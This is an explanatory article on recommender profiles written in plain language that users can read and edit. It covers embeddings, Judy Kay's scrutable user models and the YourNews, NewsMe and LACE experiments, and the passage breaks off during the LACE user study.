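# Recommender profiles written in plain language that users can read and edit

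## What it means for a profile to be readable and correctable

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as films, posts or news articles, for a particular person. Netflix uses one to fill its home page, and X uses one to order its main timeline. The information the system stores about a person's interests is called a profile (or a user model in older research). In most systems the profile is a list of numbers. Since the 1990s, a smaller line of research has tried to replace or supplement these numbers with ordinary words, so that users can read their own profiles and correct mistakes. Meta now uses this idea in Instagram and Facebook, with an editable list of interests described in *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026).

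### From clicks to a ranking

Recommender profiles are built mostly from behaviour. Netflix's help page *How Netflix's Recommendations System Works* lists a member's viewing history and ratings, how long they watched each title, the time of day, the device, and the habits of other members with similar tastes. New members can also pick a few titles they like, but their later viewing "supersedes" those choices, and recent viewing outweighs older viewing. Behavioural signals are things a person did, such as clicking on a film or abandoning it after ten minutes, while stated signals are what the person declared about their own interests. A star rating falls somewhere between the two because it is a deliberate judgement about a single item, and the system still has to infer what it implies about everything else.

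Software then compresses the history into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the user in a space where closer means more similar. Films have embeddings too, and a common way to compute the user's embedding is to average those of everything the person chose. For example, a student who normally watches comedies might watch four war films in a fortnight for a school project. In a simplified system where each film has just three numbers, for comedy, war and costume drama, a comedy is (1, 0, 0) and a war film is (0, 1, 0). If her history contains six comedies and the four war films, her average is (0.6, 0.4, 0). The system scores a new film by multiplying its numbers by hers, position by position, and adding up the results. A new comedy scores 0.6, a new war film 0.4 and a costume drama 0. Before the project, the war film would also have scored 0.

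Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, write the general case as

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

where u is the user's embedding, each d is the average embedding of one pattern of behaviour ("dog lovers" on a shopping site, say) and each w is the share of the person's activity that follows that pattern. For averaged embeddings the relation holds in expectation; for those that neural networks produce it is an approximation. The student's weights are 0.6 and 0.4. They measure how much she watched. Nothing in them separates a film she watched for school from a film she watched for pleasure.

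X's For You timeline starts from about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the code X has published. In the version released in January 2026, PPC Land reports, one neural network encodes the user, another encodes the posts, and the system selects strangers' posts by the similarity of the two embeddings. A ranker, which scores the candidates and puts them in order, then predicts how likely the user is to reply to each post, like it, repost it, or take other actions. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. X can change the weights, and the set it published in August 2026 cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). A ranker of this type predicts what a person will do with a post, which is not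 quite the same as predicting whether the person would want to see it.

Much of this can happen without knowing what the items contain, because collaborative filtering recommends from patterns in what many users chose or rated. Netflix describes it as finding communities of members with similar preferences and recommending what is popular in each community. The method became widespread through the Netflix Prize, a competition from 2006 to 2009 that offered a million dollars for a 10 per cent gain in accuracy. Quartz, which recounts this history, notes as a weakness that two viewers with similar surface tastes can want very different things from an evening. The student now counts partly as a member of the war-film community, so its favourites start to appear on her screen.

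### Why the student cannot fix it

Her profile is wrong, although every step of the calculation worked as designed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Co-Authoring the Self*. They showed users of the film site MovieLens a written summary of their tastes, and one user objected that it reflected films watched with other people and later rated. Such an error may not fade quickly, since a passing interest can keep a topic in someone's recommendations for a long time.

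Showing the student her embedding would not help. A real embedding has many more than three numbers (the synthetic shoppers that Kozaczuk and colleagues built began with 768 each), and the numbers are unlabeled. The patterns also overlap. "Coffee connoisseur" and "home barista" point in similar directions, and when there are fewer numbers than patterns, even unrelated patterns have to share numbers. So no single number represents war films, and she could not remove them from her profile by setting one number to zero.

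On Netflix, the student could work around the error by hiding films she has watched. According to Netflix's *How to hide titles from viewing history*, the service stops using a hidden title for recommendations unless the member watches it again. This would probably work for her, because the error comes from four films and she can guess which. But she still wouldn't see what the software had concluded from those films, and if she couldn't guess the source of an error, she wouldn't know which titles to hide.

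Indirect controls like these proved rather weak on YouTube. Mozilla's 2022 audit, *Does This Button Work?*, drew on data from 22,722 volunteers about their use of the site's controls. Removing a video from the watch history cut similar unwanted recommendations by 29 per cent, Deccan Herald reported, and the "dislike" button cut them by 12 per cent. The strongest control, "Don't recommend channel", cut them by 43 per cent. A person who can act only through behaviour is even worse off. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) points out that such a person would have to change their history drastically before the recommendations matched their current interests.

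Asking people what they want has limits, because their stated preferences often differ from their revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young American adults who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They deliberately excluded people who showed no such gap, so the interviews explain how people experience the gap but not how common it is. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared stated and revealed preferences in six months of logs from a news app. The categories that users had selected matched their clicks better than chance but covered only part of what they clicked on most. Many clicks also came from parts of the app other than the recommended list, so a click is not always a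 response to a recommendation.

### Reading, editing and effect

A natural-language profile describes a user in ordinary words, as prose or a list of interests, and the recommender uses it as input. The student's might read, "Enjoys light comedies. Strong interest in films about the Second World War." She would spot the mistake in a few seconds. If software writes a paragraph for display while the ranker still uses the embedding, the paragraph has no effect on the recommendations.

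In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed that recommenders should work from natural-language profiles alone. They call language scrutable when it is short and clear enough for the person to review and edit directly. A longer profile can describe more of someone's tastes, but it takes more effort to check, and people who find checking tedious will not do it.

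A plain-language profile can have three separate properties: the user can read it, the user can edit it, and the edits change what the system recommends. Discussions of these profiles tend not to distinguish the three, but each is missing from some existing systems.

Kozaczuk and colleagues make user profiles readable but not editable. They train a second network to split user embeddings into separate patterns, then have a language model name each pattern based on the histories of users who show it and users who do not. An analyst could then see that a user's embedding strongly shows the "war-film viewer" pattern. The names are labels for people who study audiences, and the method leaves the original embedding system unchanged, so correcting a label would not correct anything else.

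MovieLens users could read and edit their summaries, and 216 people edited theirs, but the edits did not affect the site's regular recommender. A user could correct the text and still get the same films. Pressing a button on YouTube has some effect, but the user never sees a profile.

Guo and colleagues call an interest list legible when people can judge from it whether the system's inferences fit them. They require separate evidence to show that the recommender acts on the list. They therefore asked users to rate the displayed interests, and the users judged about 88.5 per cent of them accurate. In a different experiment, they tested the effect of edits by switching off parts of the system that carries an edit through to the feed. The screen shows only a selection from a larger set of interests, and the recommender also draws on internal state that no one can read.

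A recommender is steerable if its output changes in the intended direction when someone edits the profile, but an edit can also have the opposite effect. When Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, added sentences asking for less of some topic, one of the two ranking methods they compared moved films on that topic up the list. A method that measures similarity between texts might do this because "does not want war films" still contains the words "war films".

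An edit can also take effect without making users happier. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), an interview drew out preferences that participants had not written down by themselves. Participants approved the additions but did not prefer the resulting feeds, apparently because the longer descriptions buried the few things that mattered most to them. The researchers have since added a step in which users rank their priorities. Users may therefore approve of a profile's text without approving of what the ranker does with it.

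### Four reasons for an edit

Published lists of the reasons people edit their profiles largely overlap. Both Radlinski and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues mention errors, new tastes, special contexts and aspirations. The differences between these reasons are easy to miss because any of them can lead to the same edit, such as the student deleting the sentence about the Second World War.

She may be correcting a false inference. If she never cared for war films, the sentence was untrue when the software wrote it, and the system should discount the four films as evidence of her taste, past or present. A user can also rewrite a sentence instead of deleting it. In a hypothetical example from Radlinski and colleagues, a bad rating for *Saving Private Ryan* becomes a statement that the user dislikes films about the Second World War. The user replaces it with a dislike of violence, except in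 films with great cinematography. A user may also add something that viewing history could hardly reveal, such as a wish to avoid films in which a dog dies, which is perhaps best counted as correcting an omission.

Or she may have deleted the sentence because she changed her mind. The project grew into a real interest that lasted a year and then faded. The sentence was true when the software wrote it, and the old evidence was good at the time. This is the only case in which the deletion marks a preference change, meaning a change in what the person wants rather than in what the system has inferred.

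A user may want no war films recommended while her little brother is staying for the weekend, even though she still likes them. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes a similar use, in which someone temporarily emphasises a genre or mood that departs from their long-term history. An edit made for a particular situation should expire when the situation ends, but a profile that can't mark the edit as temporary will treat it as a lasting dislike. Temporary edits are in some tension with the usual purpose of these profiles, since *SciNUP* (2025) describes natural-language profiles as capturing a fairly stable and general set of preferences within one domain.

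The last possibility is that the edit expresses an aspiration. She enjoys war films and would click on one tonight, but has decided that she watches too many. Her behaviour will keep contradicting the edit, so a system that keeps relearning from behaviour is likely to put the sentence back. Whether it does depends on which signal has priority. At Netflix, what a member watches supersedes the titles they picked at sign-up. Guo and colleagues instead separate inferred interests, which the system derives from behaviour, from declared interests, which the user adds or confirms, and store the user's additions and removals where later inference cannot overwrite them. This works well for an aspiration but less well for the weekend with the little brother, because the removal stays in force until the student remembers to undo it.

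After the deletion, the text is identical in all four cases, so a system that keeps only the current text, as the news app in Park's audit did, cannot tell them apart later. Suppose the system instead kept a dated record of every change and the source of each entry, and the student had approved each change. Would that be an accountable record of how her preferences changed, or only of how their description changed?

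## Judy Kay's scrutable user models: storing the evidence behind each belief

Since the 1990s, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has built user models that record dates and sources. Most are for teaching software, where a profile describes what a student knows as well as what the student wants, but one of the earliest was for recommending films. Kay's *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (1994) describes two uses of um, a set of programs for building user models. Coaching programs used it to teach people more about their text editor, and a movie advisor used it to build a profile of a viewer and filter a database of films. People could check their own profiles with um's viewing tools. In the text-editor experiments, the user model was associated with more learning, but it may not have been the cause.

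### Questions a user should be able to ask

*Learner Control* (Kay, 2001) gives several reasons for opening a user model to the person it describes. The model holds personal information, which people should be able to see and control. They can also judge whether it is correct, which matters because a system may infer too much from too little evidence. Programmers are more accountable if they know users will have access to what they build. In teaching, seeing the model may help students reflect on their progress and plan what to learn next.

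That last benefit hardly applies to a film recommender, but Kay's discussion of "hunting" does. Hunting happens when a user tries to work out how a system behaves while the system is modeling the user, so each keeps changing in response to the other. The student from the previous section would be hunting if she played comedies she didn't want to watch just to push the war films off her screen.

Kay's main reason for making user models scrutable, in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001), is that users should be able to feel in control. The article also cites the European Community's 1995 data protection directive, which entitled people to an intelligible form of the data about them and to any available information about its source. A readable paragraph about someone's tastes could be intelligible but still leave out where the data came from.

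The article's main example is an imaginary recommender called Mynews, a personalised newspaper of the kind that researchers later built with editable profiles. A reader named Jane finds a story about a Flipper film among her headlines and wonders why. She should be able to find out that her profile contains the belief that she likes such films, and that this belief is based on her own high ratings and her orders from an online service that passes information to the profile. She might also wonder what a different reader would see, and whether she is missing something.

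In a 2008 talk, *Lost fragments from the Diamond Age*, Kay used the example of Nell, the girl in Neal Stephenson's novel whose interactive book teaches her. When the book starts a lesson on the composer Anne Boyd, Nell wants to know why it chose this subject, why now, and what it thinks she already knows. *Scrutable AIED*, a later handbook chapter by Kay, proposes such questions as a benchmark for developers, who should design a system so that a learner can answer at least some of them. The chapter treats scrutability in terms of how much effort a person needs to understand the system.

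Kay's definition of a scrutable model is stricter than that of Radlinski and colleagues because the owner must be able to see both the model and the processes that contributed to its conclusions. The sentence "Strong interest in films about the Second World War" in a student's profile is short and clear enough to meet their definition, but Kay's also requires that the student be able to trace it to the four films she watched for school.

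Ordinary words help with a problem Kay raises in *Learner Control*. A student can't correct the entry "minuend" in a profile of her arithmetic if she doesn't know that the word means the number from which another is subtracted. Kay therefore wanted explanations of the terms, along with an overview of the whole model and tools for examining its details.

### Accretion and resolution

A system can answer questions about its sources only if it has kept them. Kay's method, the accretion representation, is described in *Accretion Representation for Scrutable Student Modelling* (2000). The system accumulates evidence about a person, records its dates, and interprets it only when a program needs a value.

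um already worked along these lines. Kobsa (2001), in *Generic User Modeling Systems*, describes it as keeping, for each piece of information about a user, a list of evidence that it is true and evidence that it is false. Each item on the list has a date, a source and a type. The type distinguishes, for instance, what a program observed from what the user entered, and both from what a program inferred by applying a rule.

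Personis, the group's later server for user models, stores each model as a tree. The leaves are called components, and each holds the evidence about one attribute, such as a person's liking for a kind of music. Personis' *Introduction* describes two operations, "tell" and "ask".

1. A program that has learned something about the user tells the model.
2. Personis adds the time, the program's registered name and the type of evidence, then appends the item to the component's list. It does not calculate a new value.
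3. Later, a program asks for the value of the component.
4. A filter selects the evidence that this program may see.
5. A function called a resolver interprets the selected evidence and returns a value.

The resolver may be a one-line rule or a complex statistical calculation, and different programs can use different resolvers. Given the same evidence about someone's location, one resolver might return "room 123", another "at work" and another a latitude and longitude.

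Postponing the calculation also lets contradictory evidence stay in the model. The advice in the Personis documentation is to "embrace inconsistency". Other research systems of the 1990s tried to remove contradictions. Kobsa describes how UMT, for example, searched for conflicts among its assumptions about a user and applied strategies to resolve them. He found that commercial systems around 2000 tended to go directly from what a user did to what the site showed, without recording the user's interests, so there was no belief for the user to inspect.

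The accretion method normally keeps evidence from outside the system for the long term, but it handles the system's own inferences differently. This distinction makes sense because a program can repeat an inference from the old evidence but can't go back and observe what somebody watched in March.

### Two answers from the same evidence

Suppose a film site uses this method to model the student's interest in war films. In March it observes the four films she watches for her project. She then looks at her profile and states that war films don't interest her. In June the site observes that she has watched another war film to the end. The table shows what two resolvers would return after each event.

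| Date | Evidence | Type | Newest evidence wins | Statements outrank observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Watched four war films | Observation | Likes war films | Likes war films |
| 20 March | Said they don't interest her | Statement | Does not like them | Does not like them |
| 8 June | Watched a war film to the end | Observation | Likes war films | Does not like them |

Personis uses the newest evidence by default, according to its *Application Program Interface* documentation. The other rule uses the newest statement from the user and turns to observations only if there is no statement. Personis doesn't supply this rule, which is just an illustration, but it depends on a distinction Kay considers essential, between what users volunteer and what programs observe. *Learner Control* recommends that systems keep the two separate because a person who controls a profile can fill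 it with inaccurate information, deliberately or by mistake. Ranking evidence by type also has a precedent in a 1991 paper on tutoring systems, in which Murray sorted the arguments for and against each belief about a student by the reliability of their evidence, then compared them in that order.

Neither rule is right in every case. The statement is still the better guide if the student's little brother chose the film in June, but the newest observation is better if she has since come to like war films. The statement rule would also let one remark from March outweigh years of later viewing, a weakness it shares with Instagram's stored removals. A third rule could let a statement lapse after a year, or after ten observations against it. The site could adopt that rule at any time and apply it to the evidence it already has.

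The filter can also change the answer. If the student lets a bookshop read her statements but not her viewing history, the bookshop gets the answer "does not like them" under either rule, even in June.

Who chooses the resolver therefore matters a good deal. In Personis, the program that asks for a value can choose from the allowed resolvers. The 2008 talk includes screens from JITT, a workplace learning system that gave users some of this power. They could see everything JITT had stored about their knowledge of a concept, such as their own ratings and the documents they had opened, and could change how it interpreted that evidence. With such a control, the student could correct her profile without disputing any of the facts in it, just by telling the site to give her viewing less weight.

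### Tutor3 and the five Freds

Stored evidence is of little use to people who never look at it. Kay expected such neglect to be common, and wrote in *Learner Control* that learners might go for very long periods without using their control. A series of teaching systems she built with Marek Czarkowski tested whether people could use that control when they needed to. The systems presented adaptive hypertext, meaning web pages whose content varies with the reader. *A Scrutable Adaptive Hypertext* (Czarkowski and Kay, 2002) describes Tutor/ADAPT, which let readers see which parts of their user model had affected a page and alter the model at any time.

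*How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization of AH?* (2003) reports results from the early versions of Tutor. In a field trial of the first version, 113 students registered and 29 per cent of them explored the adaptation. Of those, 27 per cent, or about nine people, checked what the system had included or left out. Tutor2 had a more complete explanation, but users in an evaluation could not work with it, so the designers replaced it in Tutor3.

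Tutor3 asked each student a set of questions, including whether they wanted to learn the material or revise it, and used the answers to insert and remove passages. An adapted page had a link at the bottom, "How was this page adapted to you?", which led to a list of the answers that had affected the page. From there the student could open a second copy of the page, with the included text on a green background and the excluded text on red.

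Five people tested it: two adults with basic computer skills, two third-year computer science students and a secondary school pupil. Each played Fred, a fictitious student who wanted to learn Unix rather than revise it and had no interest in its history. They thought aloud while working through a sheet of tasks. They filled in Fred's profile and explained what it was for. Then they had to find the adapted text on a particular page, predict how the page would read if Fred chose to revise, and change his answer to check their prediction.

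All five understood that Fred's answers affected the pages. Fewer understood that he could use them to control the pages, although a message on the profile screen said so. One of the computer science students believed he would have no influence, while the other thought he might but didn't know how. The school pupil did not realise at first that the answers could change later.

Finding the explanation was harder still. Three participants needed help to find the link, and one found it alone. The fifth did not have to look because a browser fault opened the explanation automatically. Most could then interpret the colours, and four of the five managed to change Fred's answer. The other, an adult, understood the explanation but could not find the way back to the profile. This participant spent 50 minutes on the worksheet, while the others spent 20 to 31.

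One of the computer science students did not notice the coloured explanation for most of the session and devised another method. He changed Fred's answer, returned to the lesson and looked for differences, which let him identify the included text but not the excluded text. Kay had suggested in *Learner Control* that users might alter a model as a "what-if" experiment and would then need a way to undo the change. Such an edit is not evidence of what a person wants, but in a plain list of changes it would look as if Fred had decided to revise and then changed his mind.

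Five participants are enough to reveal obstacles but too few to show how common they are. They also judged a profile of Fred rather than their own, so nobody had to decide whether a belief about themselves was true. Tutor3's model contained only the student's own answers, so participants never met a dubious inference or conflicting evidence. They had trouble even in this simple case, so the paper concludes that scrutability is difficult to support and that designers should solve the simple case before attempting more complex models.

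In *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity*, Czarkowski and Kay (2006) attribute part of the trouble to users expecting a system to adapt to them but not expecting to control how. In a thesis of the same year, also called *A scrutable adaptive hypertext*, Czarkowski adds that examining a profile distracts people from their main task. They will rarely do it, perhaps only when something has gone wrong, so the tools have to work for someone who has never used them or has forgotten how.

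Other researchers were opening up user models at the same time. In 1996, Kristina Höök and colleagues proposed a "glass box" approach to adaptive hypertext, in which users can see how the system works. Kay groups their work with online manuals that adapt to the reader, and notes that readers may have no control over the adaptation. The 2010 interface IntrospectiveViews let people view and edit their user models. Kay's own group returned to recommendation with a mobile application that used a scrutable profile to suggest meals at a restaurant (Wasinger, Wallbank and colleagues, 2013, *Scrutable user models and personalised item recommendation in mobile lifestyle applications*).

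Kay (2026), in *Education in an Age of AI*, presents a much simpler design called OLiMent, in which students, guided by a chatbot, rate their own knowledge of topics their teacher has listed. In surveys, 70 per cent of students said in week 6 that it met their learning needs, and 77 per cent said so in week 12, though the stronger half of the class used it more. Because all the data comes from the student, there is no need to weigh statements against observations, but there is also no evidence to show a student who overrates herself.

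### What overwriting loses

Suppose the film site kept a single sentence about war films and replaced it with each change. Under the newest-evidence rule, the sentence would read "Likes war films" by June, with no trace that the student had ever denied it. If she asked why, the site could not answer from the profile. It might still have her viewing history, as Netflix does, but her statement in March would be gone.

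Keeping the evidence lets her dispute one item at a time. She could mark the four films as schoolwork, and the site would leave them out of later calculations. The June film would remain, and she could deal with it separately. If she could only rewrite the sentence, the evidence behind it would stay uncorrected, and the next calculation might produce the same mistake.

Storing the evidence reduces privacy, because a full record reveals more about a user than a sentence does. Someone who wants control over personal information may want parts of the record erased. Kay's 2008 talk lists compaction and deletion among the functions of the accretion method. But once the student deletes her March statement, the site can no longer explain the conclusions it drew from that statement.

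The stored dates also let Personis users ask about the past, for example where the system inferred they were on 1 May 2001, or how their music preferences have changed. Recovering what the system inferred at the time requires the old resolver as well as the old evidence, because a resolver that has since been rewritten may produce a different answer from the same evidence.

The second question is harder. In the student's case, the newest-evidence rule produces a history in which she liked war films, stopped liking them and started again. Under the rule that puts statements first, she changed her mind once, in March. She may never have liked them. The date and source of her statement show that she made it on 20 March, but not whether she was reporting a change in taste or correcting a mistake.

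## YourNews and LACE: two experiments with opposite results

Kay's group studied whether people could find, understand and change a profile. Two experiments tested whether such changes improve recommendations, with seemingly opposite results. In 2007, students using an experimental news site called YourNews got worse recommendations when they could edit their profiles. In 2023, computer scientists got better recommendations after editing their profiles in LACE, which recommends research papers.

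### A profile made of keywords

Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007), in *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, describe YourNews as a website that gathered stories from 62 news feeds and sorted them into eight topics. Each topic had its own profile, which the system built from the stories the user opened. It gave every word in a story a weight, which was higher if the word was frequent in that story but rare in others, and kept the 100 words with the highest weights. It then scored new stories by cosine similarity:

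score = (p · a) / (|p| |a|)

where p is the list of weights in the profile and a is the list of weights in the story. The score is 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. The system also marked down older stories.

The profile appeared beside the headlines as a list of keywords, with the most heavily weighted in the largest type. Users could click a keyword to cross it out, which stopped the system from using it, and click again to restore it. They could also type in their own keywords. The site reordered the headlines immediately after each change. Pointing at a headline displayed that story's main keywords, which helped users guess which stories an edit would move.

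Ahn and colleagues made the reordering instant in response to an earlier experiment, reported in Wærn's *User Involvement in Automatic Filtering* (2004). By their account, Wærn found that editing could improve a bad or incomplete profile but typically damaged a good one. Wærn's participants had to wait for the next batch of news to see the effect of their edits. Ahn and colleagues expected people who saw the effect immediately to learn from their mistakes.

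*Can readers understand their profiles?* (Rudström and Waern, 2005) gave another reason for caution. Readers' changes to profiles that the system had learned did not improve them, and the profiles readers rated highly filtered no better than those they rated poorly. Starting from a profile the reader had written did help, even after the system had learned from the reader's feedback.

### Ten students and 55 edits

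In the YourNews experiment, ten graduate students at the University of Pittsburgh acted as information analysts and reported on two subjects from the news of autumn 2006, school shootings and food contamination. Each student had the profile editor for one subject and used the same recommender with the profile hidden for the other.

The subjects came for two sessions in the same week. The first used the news as of 6 October and the second the news as of 15 October, with 15 minutes for each subject to collect passages for the report. Annotators judged the relevance of all 456 stories that the system had shown to anyone. Ahn and colleagues used these judgements to calculate precision, the share of recommended stories that were relevant. They did not score the profiles directly, so a profile's quality can be judged only by the stories it recommended.

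In the second session, precision was above 0.9 without the editor, but with it the ten students' precision for the top 20 stories averaged only 0.71. Ahn and colleagues report a significant difference between the systems, although their test treated the two sets of results as independent when the same students produced both.

The students' reports were worse too. Of the items they chose, 87 per cent were relevant without the editor and 75 per cent with it. The annotators had divided each subject into about nine main events. Reports on food contamination covered 75 per cent of these events without the editor and 60 per cent with it, and reports on school shootings covered 78 per cent without it and 71 per cent with it.

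The table shows what each student did with the editor.

| Subject | Student | Keywords added | Keywords removed | Precision, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.61 |
| Food | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Food | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.52 |
| Food | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Food | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Shootings | 5 | 1 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Shootings | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Shootings | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Shootings | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 |
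| Shootings | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Students who edited more tended to get worse lists. The number of edits accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in precision for school shootings, but only 16 per cent for food contamination. Student 5 has a large influence on the school shootings result, where each edit goes with a loss of about four percentage points of precision across all five students, but about two when Student 5 is excluded.

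Removing keywords seems to have done more harm than adding them. Ahn and colleagues found that their lines fitted best when they counted each removal as about four additions, and they took this as some evidence that removals were about four times as harmful. But Student 5 made 15 of the 29 removals, so the figure of four is little more than a guess.

It is easy to see how a removal could do damage, though. Suppose a profile on food contamination has just three keywords: "coli" (from E. coli) and "spinach" with a weight of 2 each, and "outbreak" with a weight of 1. If every word in a story has a weight of 1, crossing out "coli" changes the scores like this:

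| Story | Its keywords | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated spinach | coli, spinach | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Contaminated lettuce | coli, lettuce, outbreak | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| A spinach recipe | spinach, recipe | 0.47 | 0.63 |

The recipe now ties with the story about contaminated spinach and ranks above the one about lettuce. The word "coli" had indicated that the user wanted news about spinach rather than recipes.

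Ahn and colleagues suspect that some students removed a word as useful as "coli" to get rid of stories they had already read. YourNews was poor at recognising repeated news, and many students complained that the same information kept appearing at the top. A student who removes "coli" for this reason still wants news about contamination, but not the same news again. The four reasons for an edit described earlier don't quite cover this.

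Causation may also run partly in the other direction, because people with poor recommendations have more reason to edit. Student 5's precision was already below 0.4 at the start of the second session and later fell below 0.3. That student's precision was 0.95 on the other subject, without the editor, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain the low scores.

### Preferring the worse system

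The students nevertheless gave the version with the editor higher average ratings for overall experience (3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.40 without the editor) and sense of control (3.25, compared with 2.90). (Ahn and colleagues print the scale in reverse but interpret high scores as favourable.) The students were equally confident in both versions' ability to find useful information.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that users prefer transparency and control, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest change was in the opposite direction, with students' rating of how useful it was to add keywords falling from 4.1 after the first session to 2.9 after the second. In interviews, many felt the editor gave them more control but still not enough. They also found the keywords for individual stories more useful than the display of their whole profile.

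The instant reordering did not teach the students to edit well. Ahn and colleagues think the students couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones, just as Wærn's participants couldn't tell good profiles from bad.

A later film experiment partly supports this explanation. In *Hypothetical Recommendation*, Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015) analysed the edits of 129 people who had imported old film ratings from sites such as Netflix and IMDb. Participants could add, delete or re-rate films. One group saw new recommendations after every change, and the other did not. People who saw them thought their recommendations had become 16 per cent more accurate, although on average the accuracy had not changed. The result was slightly short of statistical significance (p = 0.075), and the group without feedback perceived almost no improvement.

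Deletions worked better in LACE than in YourNews. Among participants whose first recommendations were poor, each deletion by someone with feedback reduced the error in predicted ratings by more than 4 per cent on average. Deletions without feedback did not help. The interface drew lines from each recommendation to the films responsible for it, so people could see which films had caused a bad suggestion before deleting anything. This is close to what Kay wanted from a scrutable model. However, the estimate comes from only 21 people, and deletions were the rarest kind of edit.

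### NewsMe, where hardly anyone edited

A second news site from Pittsburgh used whole articles instead of keywords. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky's *NewsMe* let readers put a story on a list of news to track or on a blacklist, and later move or remove it. The comparison version tracked every story the reader opened. Twenty graduate students again played analysts. Each researched two assigned subjects, the civil war in Iraq and the American car market, using a different version for each.

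Neither version gave significantly better recommendations. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky still warn that editing can do harm, because the students who edited most did badly. In the second of three stages, only four students changed their lists. Two made a single change each and got ordinary results. The other two made five and eight changes, and each had the lowest precision of the ten students using the editor for that subject. Both came last again in the final stage.

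Two people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and precision also fell sharply for a student who changed nothing. That student had the best list on Iraq in the second stage, with a precision of 52 per cent, and one of the worst in the third, with 6 per cent. At most, the NewsMe results suggest that the problem in YourNews was not specific to keywords.

### How LACE groups papers under concepts

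LACE, which Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023), in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, designed to be both accurate and editable, describes a user by a list of short phrases such as "sentiment analysis". They call these phrases concepts. Each concept stands for a group of sentences from documents the user has saved or written, and the system builds the profile and ranks new documents as follows:

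1. A language model turns every sentence in the user's documents into an embedding. A language model also makes an embedding for each phrase in a large inventory of concepts.
2. LACE selects the concepts whose embeddings are closest to the user's sentences. These form the profile.
3. It divides the sentences among the selected concepts so that the total distance between sentences and concepts is as small as possible. The method, called optimal transport, can split a sentence between concepts.
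4. For each concept, it averages the embeddings of the sentences in its group.
5. It compares each new document with the averages closest to it, and ranks the documents by distance.

The average for concept i is

vᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼᵢ sⱼ / Σⱼ qⱼᵢ

where sⱼ is the embedding of sentence j and qⱼᵢ is the amount of that sentence assigned to the concept. Two people can both have "sentiment analysis" in their profiles but different averages for it, because they have read different papers.

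Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and a researcher has saved four sentences. Two are about retrieving passages of text, at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), and two are about sentiment analysis, at (0, 1) and (0.2, 0.8). LACE groups them under "passage retrieval", with an average of (0.9, 0.1), and "sentiment analysis", with an average of (0.1, 0.9). A new retrieval paper at (0.9, 0.1) is at distance 0 from the first average, so LACE ranks it first.

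The researcher can now change the profile in two ways. The first is to select concepts. If she marks "passage retrieval" as unwanted, LACE ignores that average and compares the new paper only with (0.1, 0.9). The distance rises from 0 to 1.13, and the paper drops down the list. Marking "sentiment analysis" as the only concept she wants has the same effect in this small profile.

The other way is to add, delete or rename a concept. LACE then divides the sentences among the concepts again and recalculates the averages, so deleting a concept does not delete the sentences assigned to it. If she deletes "passage retrieval", all four sentences go to "sentiment analysis", whose average becomes (0.5, 0.5). Retrieval papers and sentiment papers are then equally close to her profile. In a profile with many concepts, the effect would be spread across more of them, but the evidence would still be in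 the profile under other concepts. Kay's approach would let her dispute the evidence itself.

Adding a concept is similarly limited because LACE can only fill it with sentences from documents the user already has. This works for an interest the system overlooked, but not for an entirely new one. Mysore and colleagues regard adding new interests as closer to search.

### Accuracy before anyone edits

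Mysore and colleagues first tested LACE without any profile edits, on recommending research papers and TED talks and on matching papers to peer reviewers. In the recommendation tests, they hid some of the documents that people had saved and checked whether LACE would recommend them. They scored the results with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the wanted items are nearer the top of the list.

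On one collection from CiteULike, a site where researchers saved papers, LACE scored 29.4 for papers that were new to the system. A simpler method, which ranks papers by their distance from the nearest saved paper, scored 26.3. LACE also did better at matching papers to reviewers. For TED talks, the two methods scored almost the same, at 17.9 and 17.5.

LACE did worse than collaborative filtering on papers that other users had already saved, scoring 8.9 against 16.8. But when Mysore and colleagues used LACE to reorder the top 100 results from collaborative filtering, the score rose to 24.9. An editable profile can therefore supplement the usual methods.

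When they ranked new papers by the concepts' own embeddings instead of the averages of the user's sentences, the score fell from 29.4 to 12.7. Most of the accuracy evidently depends on the documents behind the concepts. This is slightly awkward for a readable profile, because the user sees a label such as "sentiment analysis" while the ranker uses an average that nobody can read.

The researchers then simulated edits for 14 common concepts, using 20 users with each concept in their profiles, for a total of 280 cases. They measured the share of the material on a concept that appeared in the top 20 recommendations. Selecting the concept raised this share from 36.7 to 49.8 per cent, and rejecting it lowered the share to 25.9 per cent. A good deal of the topic remained after rejection, presumably because related concepts still covered it. Replacing a concept with a near-synonym hardly changed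 the accuracy of the recommendations, as a user would expect.

### Twenty computer scientists

For the user study, 20 computer science researchers each submitted papers or authors that interested them. Mysore and colleagues expanded these into sets of 20 to 25 papers, partly by sampling from the reference lists. They deliberately let some unwanted papers into the sets so that participants would have something to fix.

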